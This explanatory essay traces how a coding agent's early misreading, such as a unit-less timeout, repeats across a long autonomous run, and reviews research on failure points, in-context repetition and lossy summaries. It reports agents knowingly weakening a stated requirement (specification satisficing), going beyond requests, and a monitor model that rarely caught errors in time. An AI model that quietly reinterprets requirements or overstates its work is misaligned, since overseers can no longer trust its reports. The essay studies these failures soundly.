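# How one wrong early decision spreads through a long autonomous coding run

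## Long coding runs and the difference between random and systematic error

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it reports a task done. Agents such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot's agent and Cursor came into wide use in 2025. Programmers sometimes ask them to make the same change in many places, such as replacing several hundred calls to an old function that each differ slightly. The instructions seldom cover every case, so the agent has to decide how to interpret them in the cases they leave open. If it chooses the wrong interpretation, it may apply it every time the same case comes up. The finished code then repeats one mistake in many places, and the consistency makes the mistake look intentional.

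Measurement scientists have long distinguished systematic errors, which repeat, from random errors, which scatter. The distinction also applies to code, with some changes. Using it requires knowing how an agent works through a long task.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program adds standing instructions and a list of available tools to the user's request and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

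Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, calls the program around the model the harness. The harness provides the tools and manages what the model sees. The guide divides the agent's work into gathering context, acting and verifying. In the guide's example, an agent asked to fix failing tests might run them, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit those files, and run the tests again.

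A run is the sequence of steps one agent takes on a task, and researchers call the record of it a trajectory. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) count one piece of reasoning plus one action as a step. They studied 1,794 runs by seven models, mostly from 2025, on a collection of command-line tasks, and the failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. A run that makes several hundred edits can be much longer. A run usually stops when the model judges that it has finished, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the result as something the agent "believes works".

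The context is the text the model receives when it produces its next step. It contains the request, the standing instructions, any project notes the harness loads, the files the agent has opened and the output of the commands it has run. Bolin points out that in Codex, each new prompt within a turn begins with an exact copy of the previous one. An edit the agent made at the start of a run therefore stays in the context while it makes later ones. A file the agent has never opened is missing from the context, even if it is highly relevant to the work.

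Every model's context has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long run approaches this limit, the harness replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Claude Code replaces the text with a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, though Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, so a user cannot simply read everything the model carries forward.

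An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do part of the work. Anthropic gives each subagent its own context window and standing instructions, and the agent that started it gets back only a summary. A subagent begins without the earlier conversation unless the user or the agent creates it as a fork, which begins with a copy of that conversation.

Agents rely heavily on the test suite to check their work. A test suite is a set of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with what is expected. Much code communicates with systems that a test cannot conveniently use, such as a bank or a distant server, so programmers write a stand-in, called a test double or, loosely, a mock. In *Test Doubles*, a chapter on practice at Google, Trenk and Bly describe a simulated credit card service that reports success for any card and amount. A test with this stand-in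 can confirm that the program refuses an expired card, because the program checks the date before it contacts the service. The same test would pass if the program charged a hundred times the right amount. Trenk and Bly call how closely a stand-in behaves like the real thing its fidelity, and they advise engineers to supplement such tests with larger ones that use the real service.

Agents often use stand-ins, or mocks, in the tests they write. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (sets of code changes) made in 2025 across 2,168 software projects. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They counted the mocks and did not look for errors behind them, but they note that a test with mocks guarantees success only if the mocks match the real implementation.

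### Four hundred timeouts

A simple hypothetical example can illustrate the whole subject. A company's program uses a network function to fetch data from other computers. Every call to the function passes a timeout, the longest time the program will wait for an answer. A new version of the function takes the timeout in milliseconds, and the company assigns an agent to update all 400 calls.

In 360 of the calls, the old unit is clear from the nearby code, for instance from a variable named `timeout_seconds`, and the agent converts the value correctly. The other 40 calls pass a bare number such as 30. These numbers are in seconds, and a comment in another file documents this, but the agent has not opened that file when it reaches the first of the 40 at change 12. It reads 30 as milliseconds and leaves it unchanged, when the correct value was 30,000. It makes the same mistake at the remaining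 39 places. At all 40, the program now times out a thousand times too soon, so a timeout that used to last 30 seconds lasts 0.03 seconds.

The code compiles because the compiler checks only that the timeout is a number, not whether it should be 30 or 30,000. The tests also pass because they use a simulated network that replies at once, so the 30-millisecond limit never runs out. The agent accurately reports that it has updated 400 calls and that all tests pass. But calls time out on the real network, where a busy or distant server often needs more than 30 milliseconds to reply.

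Including the unit in the parameter's name would have prevented the ambiguity. The tool that Codex uses to run commands also has a time limit, named `timeout_ms` in Bolin's listing, so any person or model reading a call to that tool can see the unit. A bare 30 can be read in at least two ways, and the instruction to update the calls does not settle which is meant.

### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

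In the standard definitions from the JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, systematic error is the part of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" over repeated measurements of the same thing. For example, a ruler with a worn end makes every reading slightly too long. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, as when an unsteady hand makes some readings too long and others too short. Its average over endless repetitions is generally taken to be zero.

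In a batch of code changes, each place in the code corresponds to one of the repeated measurements. A random error is a slip at one place and gives no evidence about whether other places are wrong. A systematic error repeats in the same form wherever the same case occurs, because all its instances share one cause. As with measurements, the question is whether the errors depend on one another. But random measurement errors tend to cancel when averaged, and slips in code do not. A timeout that is too long in one call does not correct a timeout that is too short in another.

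Suppose the agent had made 40 unrelated slips among its 400 changes, such as dropping a zero in one call, swapping two arguments in another, and editing the wrong line in a third. A reviewer who finds the dropped zero learns nothing about the other 39 slips and has to find and repair each one separately. With the misread timeouts, a reviewer who finds one and asks how it arose can search the code for every bare number and correct them all in an afternoon. The JCGM notes that one can apply a correction for a systematic error once it is known, but that the error and its causes may also be unknown, in which case no correction is made.

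Random and systematic errors also differ in how much the number of mistakes varies between runs. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent misreads a bare number one time in ten. If it judged each of the 40 places independently, a run would end with 4 wrong timeouts on average (40 × 0.1), give or take about 2, and only about 1.5% of runs (0.9⁴⁰) would have none. If the agent instead judged once, at change 12, and reused the result, the average would still be 4, but nine runs in ten would have no wrong timeouts and one in ten would have 40. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, would rise from about 2 to 12. A team that tried out such an agent on three or four batches would probably see no errors in any of them.

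Real batches contain both random and systematic errors. The agent that misreads 40 timeouts may also drop a zero in one of the other 360, which is still a random error.

Safety engineers use the word "systematic" differently, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000) explains that reliability engineers often call all software failures systematic, to distinguish them from random hardware failures, because a program that has failed once on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. By that usage, a single dropped zero is systematic too. Littlewood and Strigini find the term somewhat misleading, because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive, so the failures users see still have to be described in terms of probability. The engineers are referring to one faulty line that the computer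 executes repeatedly, whereas in a batch of changes the error is repeated across different lines.

One part of the engineers' definition applies to both. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, links such a failure to a definite cause and adds that only a change to the design, the process, the documentation or something similar can eliminate it. If the team repairs the 40 timeouts by hand but leaves the comment in its remote file, the next agent to work on those calls will see the same bare numbers and have no more information about them.

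### Three conditions

The failure in the timeout example is narrower than systematic error in general. It meets three conditions:

1. There is one identifiable decision at which the wrong reading entered the run.
2. Later changes depend on that decision.
3. The result has the same wrong form wherever the case recurs.

One can check for dependence by imagining that the run restarts from change 12 with the correct value and the reason for it. If the other 39 calls then come out right, they depended on the original decision. The channel is whatever carried that decision from one change to the next, such as the conversation, a note, the existing code or a written rule. Dependence on earlier mistakes is a familiar problem in long runs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied agents that worked through chains of twenty requests each, and found that an unnoticed mistake became the foundation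 of the work that followed.

Now suppose the harness gives each of the 40 bare numbers to a separate subagent with a fresh context, and all 40 subagents misread them. The final code is identical to that of the original example. The error is systematic because all 40 instances come from one cause, the same model reading the same unclear number. But none of the 40 decisions influenced another, so a correction at change 12 would leave the other 39 calls wrong. Telling the two histories apart requires reading the trajectories as well as the finished code.

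A run in the collection of Zhao and colleagues comes close to meeting the conditions in a different way. The agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site into the wrong folder, and no sign of trouble appeared until step 23, when the command to store the work in the repository failed. The decision is easy to identify and the later steps plainly depend on it, but the case does not recur. The agent decided once where it was and never faced the question again, whereas the agent with the timeouts encountered a number without a unit 40 times and could have looked up the unit on any of those occasions.

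Suppose only one of the 400 calls contains a bare number, and the agent misreads it. The agent reasons as poorly as before and the call still fails, but no later change depends on that reading, so this is an ordinary local error. Whether a bad decision spreads through the run therefore depends partly on how often the same case recurs in the code, which the agent may not know when it decides.

The case is harder to classify if all 40 calls take their timeout from one shared setting, which the agent wrongly sets to 30. All 40 calls then get the wrong timeout, but only one line is wrong, and a reviewer who reads it has seen the whole error. This error falls outside the definition as long as the agent makes no further changes based on that line. If the agent then writes new settings by the same pattern, the error has begun to recur.

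A choice repeated throughout the code is an error only if it conflicts with a fact about the code, a stated requirement, or behaviour that users rely on. Suppose the agent correctly reads the 40 numbers as seconds and writes each new value as `30 * 1000`, where the maintainer would have preferred `30000`. The maintainer may find this ugly and want all 40 changed, but it isn't an error, because the program waits as long as it should and the maintainer never expressed the preference. If the project's written conventions had ruled out arithmetic in timeouts, the 40 multiplications would be errors, though harmless ones.

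Requirements can also change after a run. Suppose the agent converts everything properly, and a month later the company decides that no call may wait longer than five seconds. Somebody then has to change many values that are all wrong in the same way. This looks just like repairing a systematic error, but the agent's decision was right given everything anyone could have known at the time, and no check during the run could have exposed a problem. It therefore seems sensible to judge a decision by the requirements in force when it was made.

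The same rule applies to requirements that change during a run. In Claude Code, a user can type a correction while the agent works, and according to Anthropic the agent reads it as soon as the current tool calls finish. If the user sends the five-second limit this way at change 200, the earlier changes are out of date and need updating. Any later call that the agent still sets to 30,000 is an error.

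### Reliability and validity

In measurement science, a procedure such as an evaluation is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it. It is valid if the result reflects what the procedure was meant to capture. (Engineers also use "reliable" in a separate sense, for a machine that seldom fails.) The worn ruler is highly reliable but not valid, because it gives the same wrong length every time.

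Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, applied the two terms to coding agents. Mehta gave four models 50 real bug reports from Python projects and had each model attempt each report five times, starting from a fresh copy of the code each time. A patch, the set of edits that the agent submitted, counted as a solution if it passed the project's own tests. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs, and 44% of the runs solved the problem. On 19 of the 50 reports, all five of its patches were wrong. Mehta calls this pattern silent semantic failure. The run doesn't crash and it produces well-formed code, but the code does the wrong thing.

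One of the reports concerned astropy, a library for astronomers, which silently converted a certain kind of array to another type when a program added it to a table. The right fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. In all five of its runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet misread the task as adding a warning while leaving the conversion in place, and each run took 30 to 50 steps. GPT-5 made the same mistake within 7 steps and also failed all five runs.

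The wrong patches may be less alike than Mehta's phrase "nearly identical" suggests. On a measure of the share of code elements two patches have in common, where identical patches score 1, GPT-5's silently failing patches for the same report averaged 0.36. Patches for unrelated reports scored 0.05, but comparing against them overstates the effect of a shared mistake, since any two attempts at the same bug will touch much the same code. The figures fit a shared misreading that the model writes out somewhat differently each time. They come from repeated runs on one problem with no shared context, and such runs resemble the 40 separate subagents more than the single agent that carries a decision forward.

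In Mehta's results, agreement between runs was also a poor guide to correctness. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest success rate of the four models, 65%, but the five patches it produced for each report were the least alike, with a textual similarity of 0.13. Llama 4 Maverick's patches were more alike, at 0.31, and 18% of its runs succeeded. An agent can write different code in each run and be right every time because there are many correct ways to write a fix. For example, `30000` and `30 * 1000` set the same timeout.

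Within the batch of 400 calls, the agent read bare numbers the same way in all 40 places they appeared. It decided what they meant only once, at change 12, and repeated that answer in the other 39 places, so the 40 readings together are no more evidence about the unit than the first alone. Their agreement would be some reason to trust them if they were independent. If 40 programmers, each with some knowledge of the system, had separately concluded that 30 meant 30 milliseconds, a reviewer would do well to believe them.

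## How the first wrong decision is made

The agent in the timeout example made its mistake at change 12, when it took a 30 with no unit to mean milliseconds. Most programmers would call that case ambiguous, because the instruction to update the calls did not give the unit. "Ambiguous" can describe three different situations, and the agent goes wrong for a different reason in each.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

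A case is open if the agent can't determine the answer from anything it can access. Suppose no comment or document gives the unit, and the old function no longer runs, so nobody can time it. The agent can then guess, ask, or flag the case for a person, but more reading won't help.

In a case of unread evidence, the agent could find the answer but has not looked. The timeout example is one such case, because the agent could have opened the file with the comment, or called the old function with a value of 1 and timed how long it waited.

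An agent misreads evidence when it has the answer in its context but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the agent had opened the file and found the comment saying that timeouts were in seconds. If it thought the comment described another function, it would still have left the 30 unchanged.

The finished code is the same in all three situations. The trajectory can usually be used to tell unread evidence from misread evidence, because it records which files the agent opened. Whether a case is open depends on what the agent can access. For example, if a unit is recorded only in the company's internal wiki, the case is open only when the agent cannot search the wiki. Otherwise, the wiki entry is unread evidence.

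Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a rough idea of how common each situation is. They had Claude read 95 failed runs and identify the earliest fault that led to each failure. In 4% of the runs, the task description was defective and the agent could not have known. In 26%, an agent asserted something it had never observed, and in 11% it misread or dropped an observation. In the largest group, 42%, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong choice. Most of the remaining faults were in tools or in handoffs between agents.

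These runs came from multi-agent systems, and most of the tasks were questions. Benchmark questions also have known answers, which makes open cases rare, so 4% is probably too low for ordinary programming work. In 72% of the failed runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure, which may be the more useful result. In nearly half of those runs, the evidence was already there when the error first appeared.

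### When command-line runs go wrong

Zhao and colleagues recorded when coding agents went wrong as well as why. They studied 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed. The runs covered three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2) and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where automated tests check only the final state of the machine. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run in full and decided the final labels.

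The annotators marked three points in each failed run:

- The decisive error is the one that determined the eventual failure. Its median position was step 7.
- Lock-in is the point after which the annotators saw no successful recovery. Its median position was about step 12.
- The first visible sign is the first output that showed something was wrong. Its median position was about step 16.

Within a single run, an agent typically had only one step in which to recover, although the medians suggest about five. In 39% of the failed runs it had none, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

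Step 7 also doesn't carry over to a batch of several hundred changes. Terminal-Bench tasks are fairly short, and an agent makes many of its assumptions about the machine while first exploring it. In a batch, the agent can misjudge a case only once it meets one, and the first bare number might come at change 12 or change 300.

The annotators also assigned a cause to each decisive error. The last column of this table compares these causes with the three kinds of ambiguity. The comparison is approximate, and Zhao and colleagues did not make it.

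| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs | Nearest kind of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| False premise: acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% | Unread evidence, sometimes misread |
| Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% | Misread evidence |
| Misreading a command's output | 4.4% | Misread evidence |
| Ignoring a sign that contradicts an assumption | 4.1% | Misread evidence |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% | Unread evidence |
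| Lacking knowledge of the field or the tools | 24.0% | None |
| Failing to carry out a reasonable plan | 8.8% | None |
| An obstacle in the environment | 8.8% | None |
| Other | 0.6% | None |

Zhao and colleagues group the first five causes as misuse of available information, with a combined share of 57.9%. No row covers open cases, probably because the benchmark's tasks were written to be graded by tests.

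The run that built a website in the wrong folder shows how a false premise can begin. At step 2, the agent tried to change folders with `cd`, and the command failed without printing anything. But `cd` also prints nothing when it works, so the output didn't show whether the folder had changed. The agent could have checked by printing the name of the current folder. At step 6, it tried to show the current branch and create a new one using Git, the program that stores versions of the code. Again it got no output, although Git would normally have printed something inside a repository. The annotators placed lock-in at this step, 17 steps before the first visible sign of the mistake.

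In another run, the agent had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, but got an error saying that `sudo` could not be found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the folder inside its own home folder. That home folder was `/root`, which belongs to the administrator, so the agent almost certainly had permission all along. Zhao and colleagues class this as a false premise, but it could equally be classed as misread output, so their causes are less distinct than the percentages suggest.

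Errors were common in successful runs too, and the agent recovered from at least one in 71% of them. Visible signs of trouble appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among the runs with such signs, the agent responded to at least one before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. The agent with the timeouts sees no such sign, because the code compiles and every test passes.

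Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a second model, acting as a monitor, could notice an error during a run. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 openings from 600 runs, half of which had failed. The monitor caught 18.2% of the openings that were past lock-in when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the task's main requirements. Its alarms were usually right (82%), but they came too late to help. The median warning time was zero steps, and the monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

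The requirements helped the monitor most with errors that look like normal work. It detected 22% of neglected requirements, up from 3%, and 32% of false premises, up from 15%. The requirements would not have helped with the timeouts, because the instruction never mentioned the unit. A monitor that read the first 12 changes would have seen the same 30 without a unit that the agent saw, and would have had to open the other file to find the unit.

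None of these combinations of 2025 models and harnesses passed more than 45% of the tasks. Agents now complete much longer tasks, so both the timing and the mix of causes may have changed.

### Rules applied to too many or too few cases

Newer models still act on false beliefs about their tasks. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four models released between December 2025 and September 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software projects. They chose models with openly available weights because commercial providers typically hide their models' full reasoning.

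The researchers used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to split the reasoning in the 400 runs into 76,537 claims about the task, such as what a function does or what the task requires. An agent built on the same model then checked each claim against the task statement, the original code and the documentation, and refuted 11.2% of them. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the refutations and confirmed 86.3% of that sample, which puts the share of false claims at 9.6% or more.

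Claims about the requirements were false least often, at 5.5%, compared with 13.5% for claims about existing code and 14.7% for claims about how a fix would work. Of the false claims about requirements that the researchers confirmed, two-thirds were wrong in scope. The agent understood what the requirement demanded but applied it to more or fewer cases than the task intended.

An error of scope is much like a misjudged case in a batch. The agent with the timeouts follows a sound rule, to leave a value alone if it is already in milliseconds, but wrongly applies it to 40 values that are in seconds.

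In a similar run from the study, the agent worked on a task involving iptables, a Linux firewall program that keeps its rules in lists called chains. The agent concluded that whenever a check for a rule failed, the program must also check that the chain existed. This second check is necessary for chains a user has created, but not for built-in ones, which always exist. When the researchers explained the difference, the agent removed the unnecessary check and solved the task.

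Another agent had to stop ordinary users of a forum from creating certain reserved tags. At step 28 it considered whether capital letters mattered and assumed that they did, writing "Probably exact." It had not read the forum's existing code, which converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could type LOCKED and create the reserved tag `locked`.

False claims were so common that their presence was a poor predictor of whether a run would fail. They appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, which often succeeded anyway because the agent corrected itself later or because the patch did not depend on the false claims. The newer model in each family solved considerably more tasks than its predecessor but also made more false claims (60% more in one family and 130% more in the other), largely because it made about twice as many claims in total.

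The researchers identified what was wrong with each of the 188 failed patches and searched the agent's reasoning for false claims behind the defect. They found 182 such claims across 127 patches, 61 of them about the requirements. For each claim, they replayed the run to just before the agent submitted its patch and sent a message correcting it. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of the 182 replays (89.0%). Only 21 of these replays solved the whole task, because other defects remained or the tests did not cover the behaviour in question.

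These replays are good evidence that the beliefs and the defects are linked, but weaker evidence about how the defects arose, because a message that corrects a belief also tells the agent where to look. A control message that only asked the agent to check its patch again would show how much of the 89% was due to the correction. Wang, Huang and colleagues did not study how false claims depend on one another, so their figures don't measure how often one false claim spreads through a patch.

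An agent may also form a rule from very few examples. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, an informal account of one programmer's impressions of models from late 2025, describes asking Claude Code to inspect many pairs of input and output files. Claude Code would inspect one or two pairs carefully, then stop looking at them individually and write a script to compare the rest, turning its judgement about those first pairs into a rule for all of them.

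Sometimes an agent considers the right reading of the specification, then rejects it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls this specification satisficing. In the paper's main example, the agent had to write a function for a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. The function had to use new data to repair fields that had failed to convert "while preserving structured fields", meaning the fields that had already converted correctly. The agent first planned to apply the new data only to the failed fields. It then noticed that this would lose some error messages it wanted to keep, so it switched to a design that could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, it called the new design "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

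Before two models wrote any code, Wang and Zhang asked them where they had decided that a requirement could be handled differently from what the task stated. GPT-5.6-Luna reported 90 such choices across 61 of 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227 across 105 tasks. DeepSeek's most common reason, given for 95 choices, was that some situations covered by the requirement would not arise. If those situations do arise, this is another error of scope.

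The counts probably overstate the problem, because asking the question encourages such reports and Wang and Zhang included choices the agent was still undecided about. Without their intervention, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 47.1% of the tasks in which it reported such a choice and 40.9% of the others, so the reports did not identify the tasks it would fail.

### Misread requests in real sessions

Programmers at work often give less complete instructions than benchmarks do. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. After a second pass removed episodes that the conversation did not support, 16,118 remained.

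The most common problem was that the agent broke an explicit instruction from the developer, which happened in 38.33% of the episodes. The agent misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% and went beyond the request in 10.20%. An episode could have more than one label, and 39% of those in which the agent went beyond the request also involved a misreading.

Underspecified requests accounted for 44.10% of the misreadings. In one session, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled. The developer, who evidently expected separate pages, then asked how to get to the next one. In another, a developer asked why one slide was in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

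When a request leaves a detail unspecified, the project files may still settle it. The rest of the website may already have had numbered pages, for example, which would have been a good reason to add them here too. The researchers worked from the conversations and generally could not see the project files, so they could not tell whether a choice was open or would have been settled by evidence in unread files.

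They also counted only the errors that a developer noticed and mentioned. The developer with the scrolling page saw the result at once and replied in the next message. Nobody can do that during an unsupervised run that updates 400 calls, and if the reviewer later approves the patch, a study like this one would miss the misreading because nobody objected to it. The 26.95% is therefore a share of the complaints and a poor measure of how often agents misread a case when nobody is watching.

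### Labels assigned in hindsight

Much of this evidence depends on someone reading a finished run and deciding where it went wrong. A reader who knows that the run failed may see a mistake in a step that looked reasonable at the time. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a run cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. It proposes restoring the run to an intermediate point, changing only the suspected part of the history, and letting the agent continue.

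This objection applies more to some of the studies than to others. The kappa values in the table measure agreement between two annotators after correcting for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Study | What the label marks | Agreement | Did anyone rerun the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The error that determined the failure, judged over the whole run | Kappa 0.83 for causes, at least 0.94 for the three points | No |
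| Wang, Huang and colleagues | A false claim whose correction might have avoided a known defect | Kappa 0.877 on which claims are false; no figure for the link to defects | Yes, 182 times, from just before submission |
| Tang and colleagues | A breakdown to which a developer objected | 79% on the form of the problem, 65% on its cause | No |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | The earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure | No second human annotator; same step as an earlier human label in 40 of 88 runs | No |

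Zhao and colleagues have the highest agreement between annotators, which shows that their labels are reliable but not that they are correct. Both annotators knew that the run had failed and worked from the same model's draft, so they could share a mistake. Wang, Huang and colleagues guarded against hindsight when they judged which claims were false, because the checking agent saw neither the patch nor the test results. But they started from the corrected patch when they traced defects back to claims, so that step lacked the same protection.

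The labelling rule can also make errors look early. Wang, Wen and colleagues asked for the earliest fault, and in 37 of 88 runs they chose an earlier step than the original labellers had. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the critical step in a failed run, has a model attribute a recurring flawed strategy to the step that introduced it. That rule would correctly select change 12 for the timeouts. But it would also select the first of 40 subagents that had misread the number independently, even though the first error didn't influence the others.

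Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such labels by restarting agents from intermediate points of failed runs and estimating the chance of success from each one. Four leading models named the first mistake in each run. For 66% of their labels, the chance of success did not fall at the named step. Models from different developers agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases, and the newest models often found mistakes in runs that had succeeded.

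This is a serious warning about labels that come from models alone, such as those of Wang, Wen and colleagues. It applies less to the labels of Zhao and colleagues, which human annotators settled. The test also has the most trouble detecting a misreading that the model makes almost every time. Suppose an agent misreads a bare number one time in ten and otherwise always succeeds. Its chance of success is 90% just before it reads the number and zero once it has misread it, so the error is easy to detect. If the agent misreads such numbers 19 times in 20, its chance falls only from 5% to zero. Twenty restarts from just before the decision would produce about one success, and the step would look harmless.

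Researchers can know what caused a failure if they plant the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection called Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. However, planted errors cannot show how an agent comes to make its own.

Hindsight also matters more for some kinds of ambiguity than for others. When the developer asked for pagination, a page that loads as the user scrolls was a defensible reading, and it became wrong only when the developer objected. But the comment giving the unit for the timeouts was in the repository before the run began, and the agent had not opened that file by change 12. Anyone can check both facts in the repository and the trajectory without knowing how the run ended.

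## How one decision spreads through later work

After change 12, the agent editing the timeouts still has 39 numbers without units to work through. Whether it looks up the unit for any of them depends on what is in its context at that point. The context may contain its earlier edit, a note about that edit, or a file that already includes it, and any of these can lead the agent to read 30 as milliseconds again in a later call. Even without them, the agent can repeat the reading if the model tends to interpret a 30 without a unit as milliseconds.

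### Earlier edits in the conversation

A language model writes each step by predicting what is likely to follow the text in its context. If the second bare number comes at change 15, the context already contains a call with a bare 30 and an edit that left the 30 alone. That pair serves as a worked example, and models are very good at continuing from examples, an ability known as in-context learning. A batch relies on this ability because it also helps keep the 360 correct conversions uniform. The agent can therefore keep treating bare numbers as milliseconds without deciding the unit again.

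Repetition may strengthen the pattern. Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites this finding in its study of small models that repeat tool calls they have just seen fail. If repeated edits have the same effect as repeated sentences, the misreading is harder to correct at change 300 than at change 15.

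*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's own mistakes affect its later answers. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

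To test whether the models made more mistakes simply because the context was getting longer, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Three very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history with no errors. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no more resistant than small ones. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the effect. Asking it to recheck its earlier total gave mixed results, partly because some models made new mistakes while rechecking.

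Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to continue the text. The setup also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they worked on each turn afresh.

The experiment fits the timeouts only loosely, because the wrong totals made further mistakes more likely in general, which is different from repeating one particular mistake. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three collections of agent tasks, looking for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, which is closer to the timeouts. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures were similar to the effect they had measured, but they relied on judgement and had no controlled comparison.

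Later work found that reasoning does not remove the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task, including code, with a failed attempt already in the context. The new solutions resembled the failed one and repeated structurally similar errors, even when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect. The effect was largest in small open models and weaker in leading ones. The results may differ from the earlier ones because Sinha and colleagues gave the models only totals, while *Contextual Drag* gave them a whole line of reasoning. A coding agent's context contains complete edits, and some harnesses also send the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

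*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether earlier errors do less harm on problems a model normally solves. For the small model Gemma2 9B, accuracy without earlier errors correlated only weakly with accuracy after two wrong turns (0.30), and the correlation was about zero after ten. On a different set of problems, the correlation after two wrong turns was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these models were partly protected on problems they normally solve.

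*The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that inserting errors into an agent's history lowered its success on simulated household tasks by 4 to 9 percentage points. But an error in the history can also help. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered unaided from 56.8% of later errors overall, and from 76.0% when they had already recovered from an error of the same type. No call fails on the simulated network, but if one had failed visibly at change 20 and the agent had traced the failure to the unit, its context would have contained a correct worked example for the remaining calls.

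The closest evidence from a coding agent comes from Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*. They began with a recorded session in which a user complained that text copied from a terminal program contained stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, had decided in its reasoning to intercept the program's copy function but had not yet written any code to do it. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from that point 15 times with the whole conversation in place, and the agent built what it had decided on every time. In six runs it raised doubts about the plan and then dismissed them. This decision was a good one, but a bad one would presumably persist in the same way.

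### Notes and summaries that drop the doubt

Suppose the agent wrote "probably milliseconds" in its reasoning at change 12, and the harness compacts the conversation at change 150. The summary might include the line "bare timeout values are already in milliseconds, leave unchanged". The "probably" is gone, and nothing in the summary suggests checking the unit. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) defines an uncertain decision handoff as the step in which one part of a system commits to a decision under uncertainty and passes the result to another part, which may receive it without the doubt.

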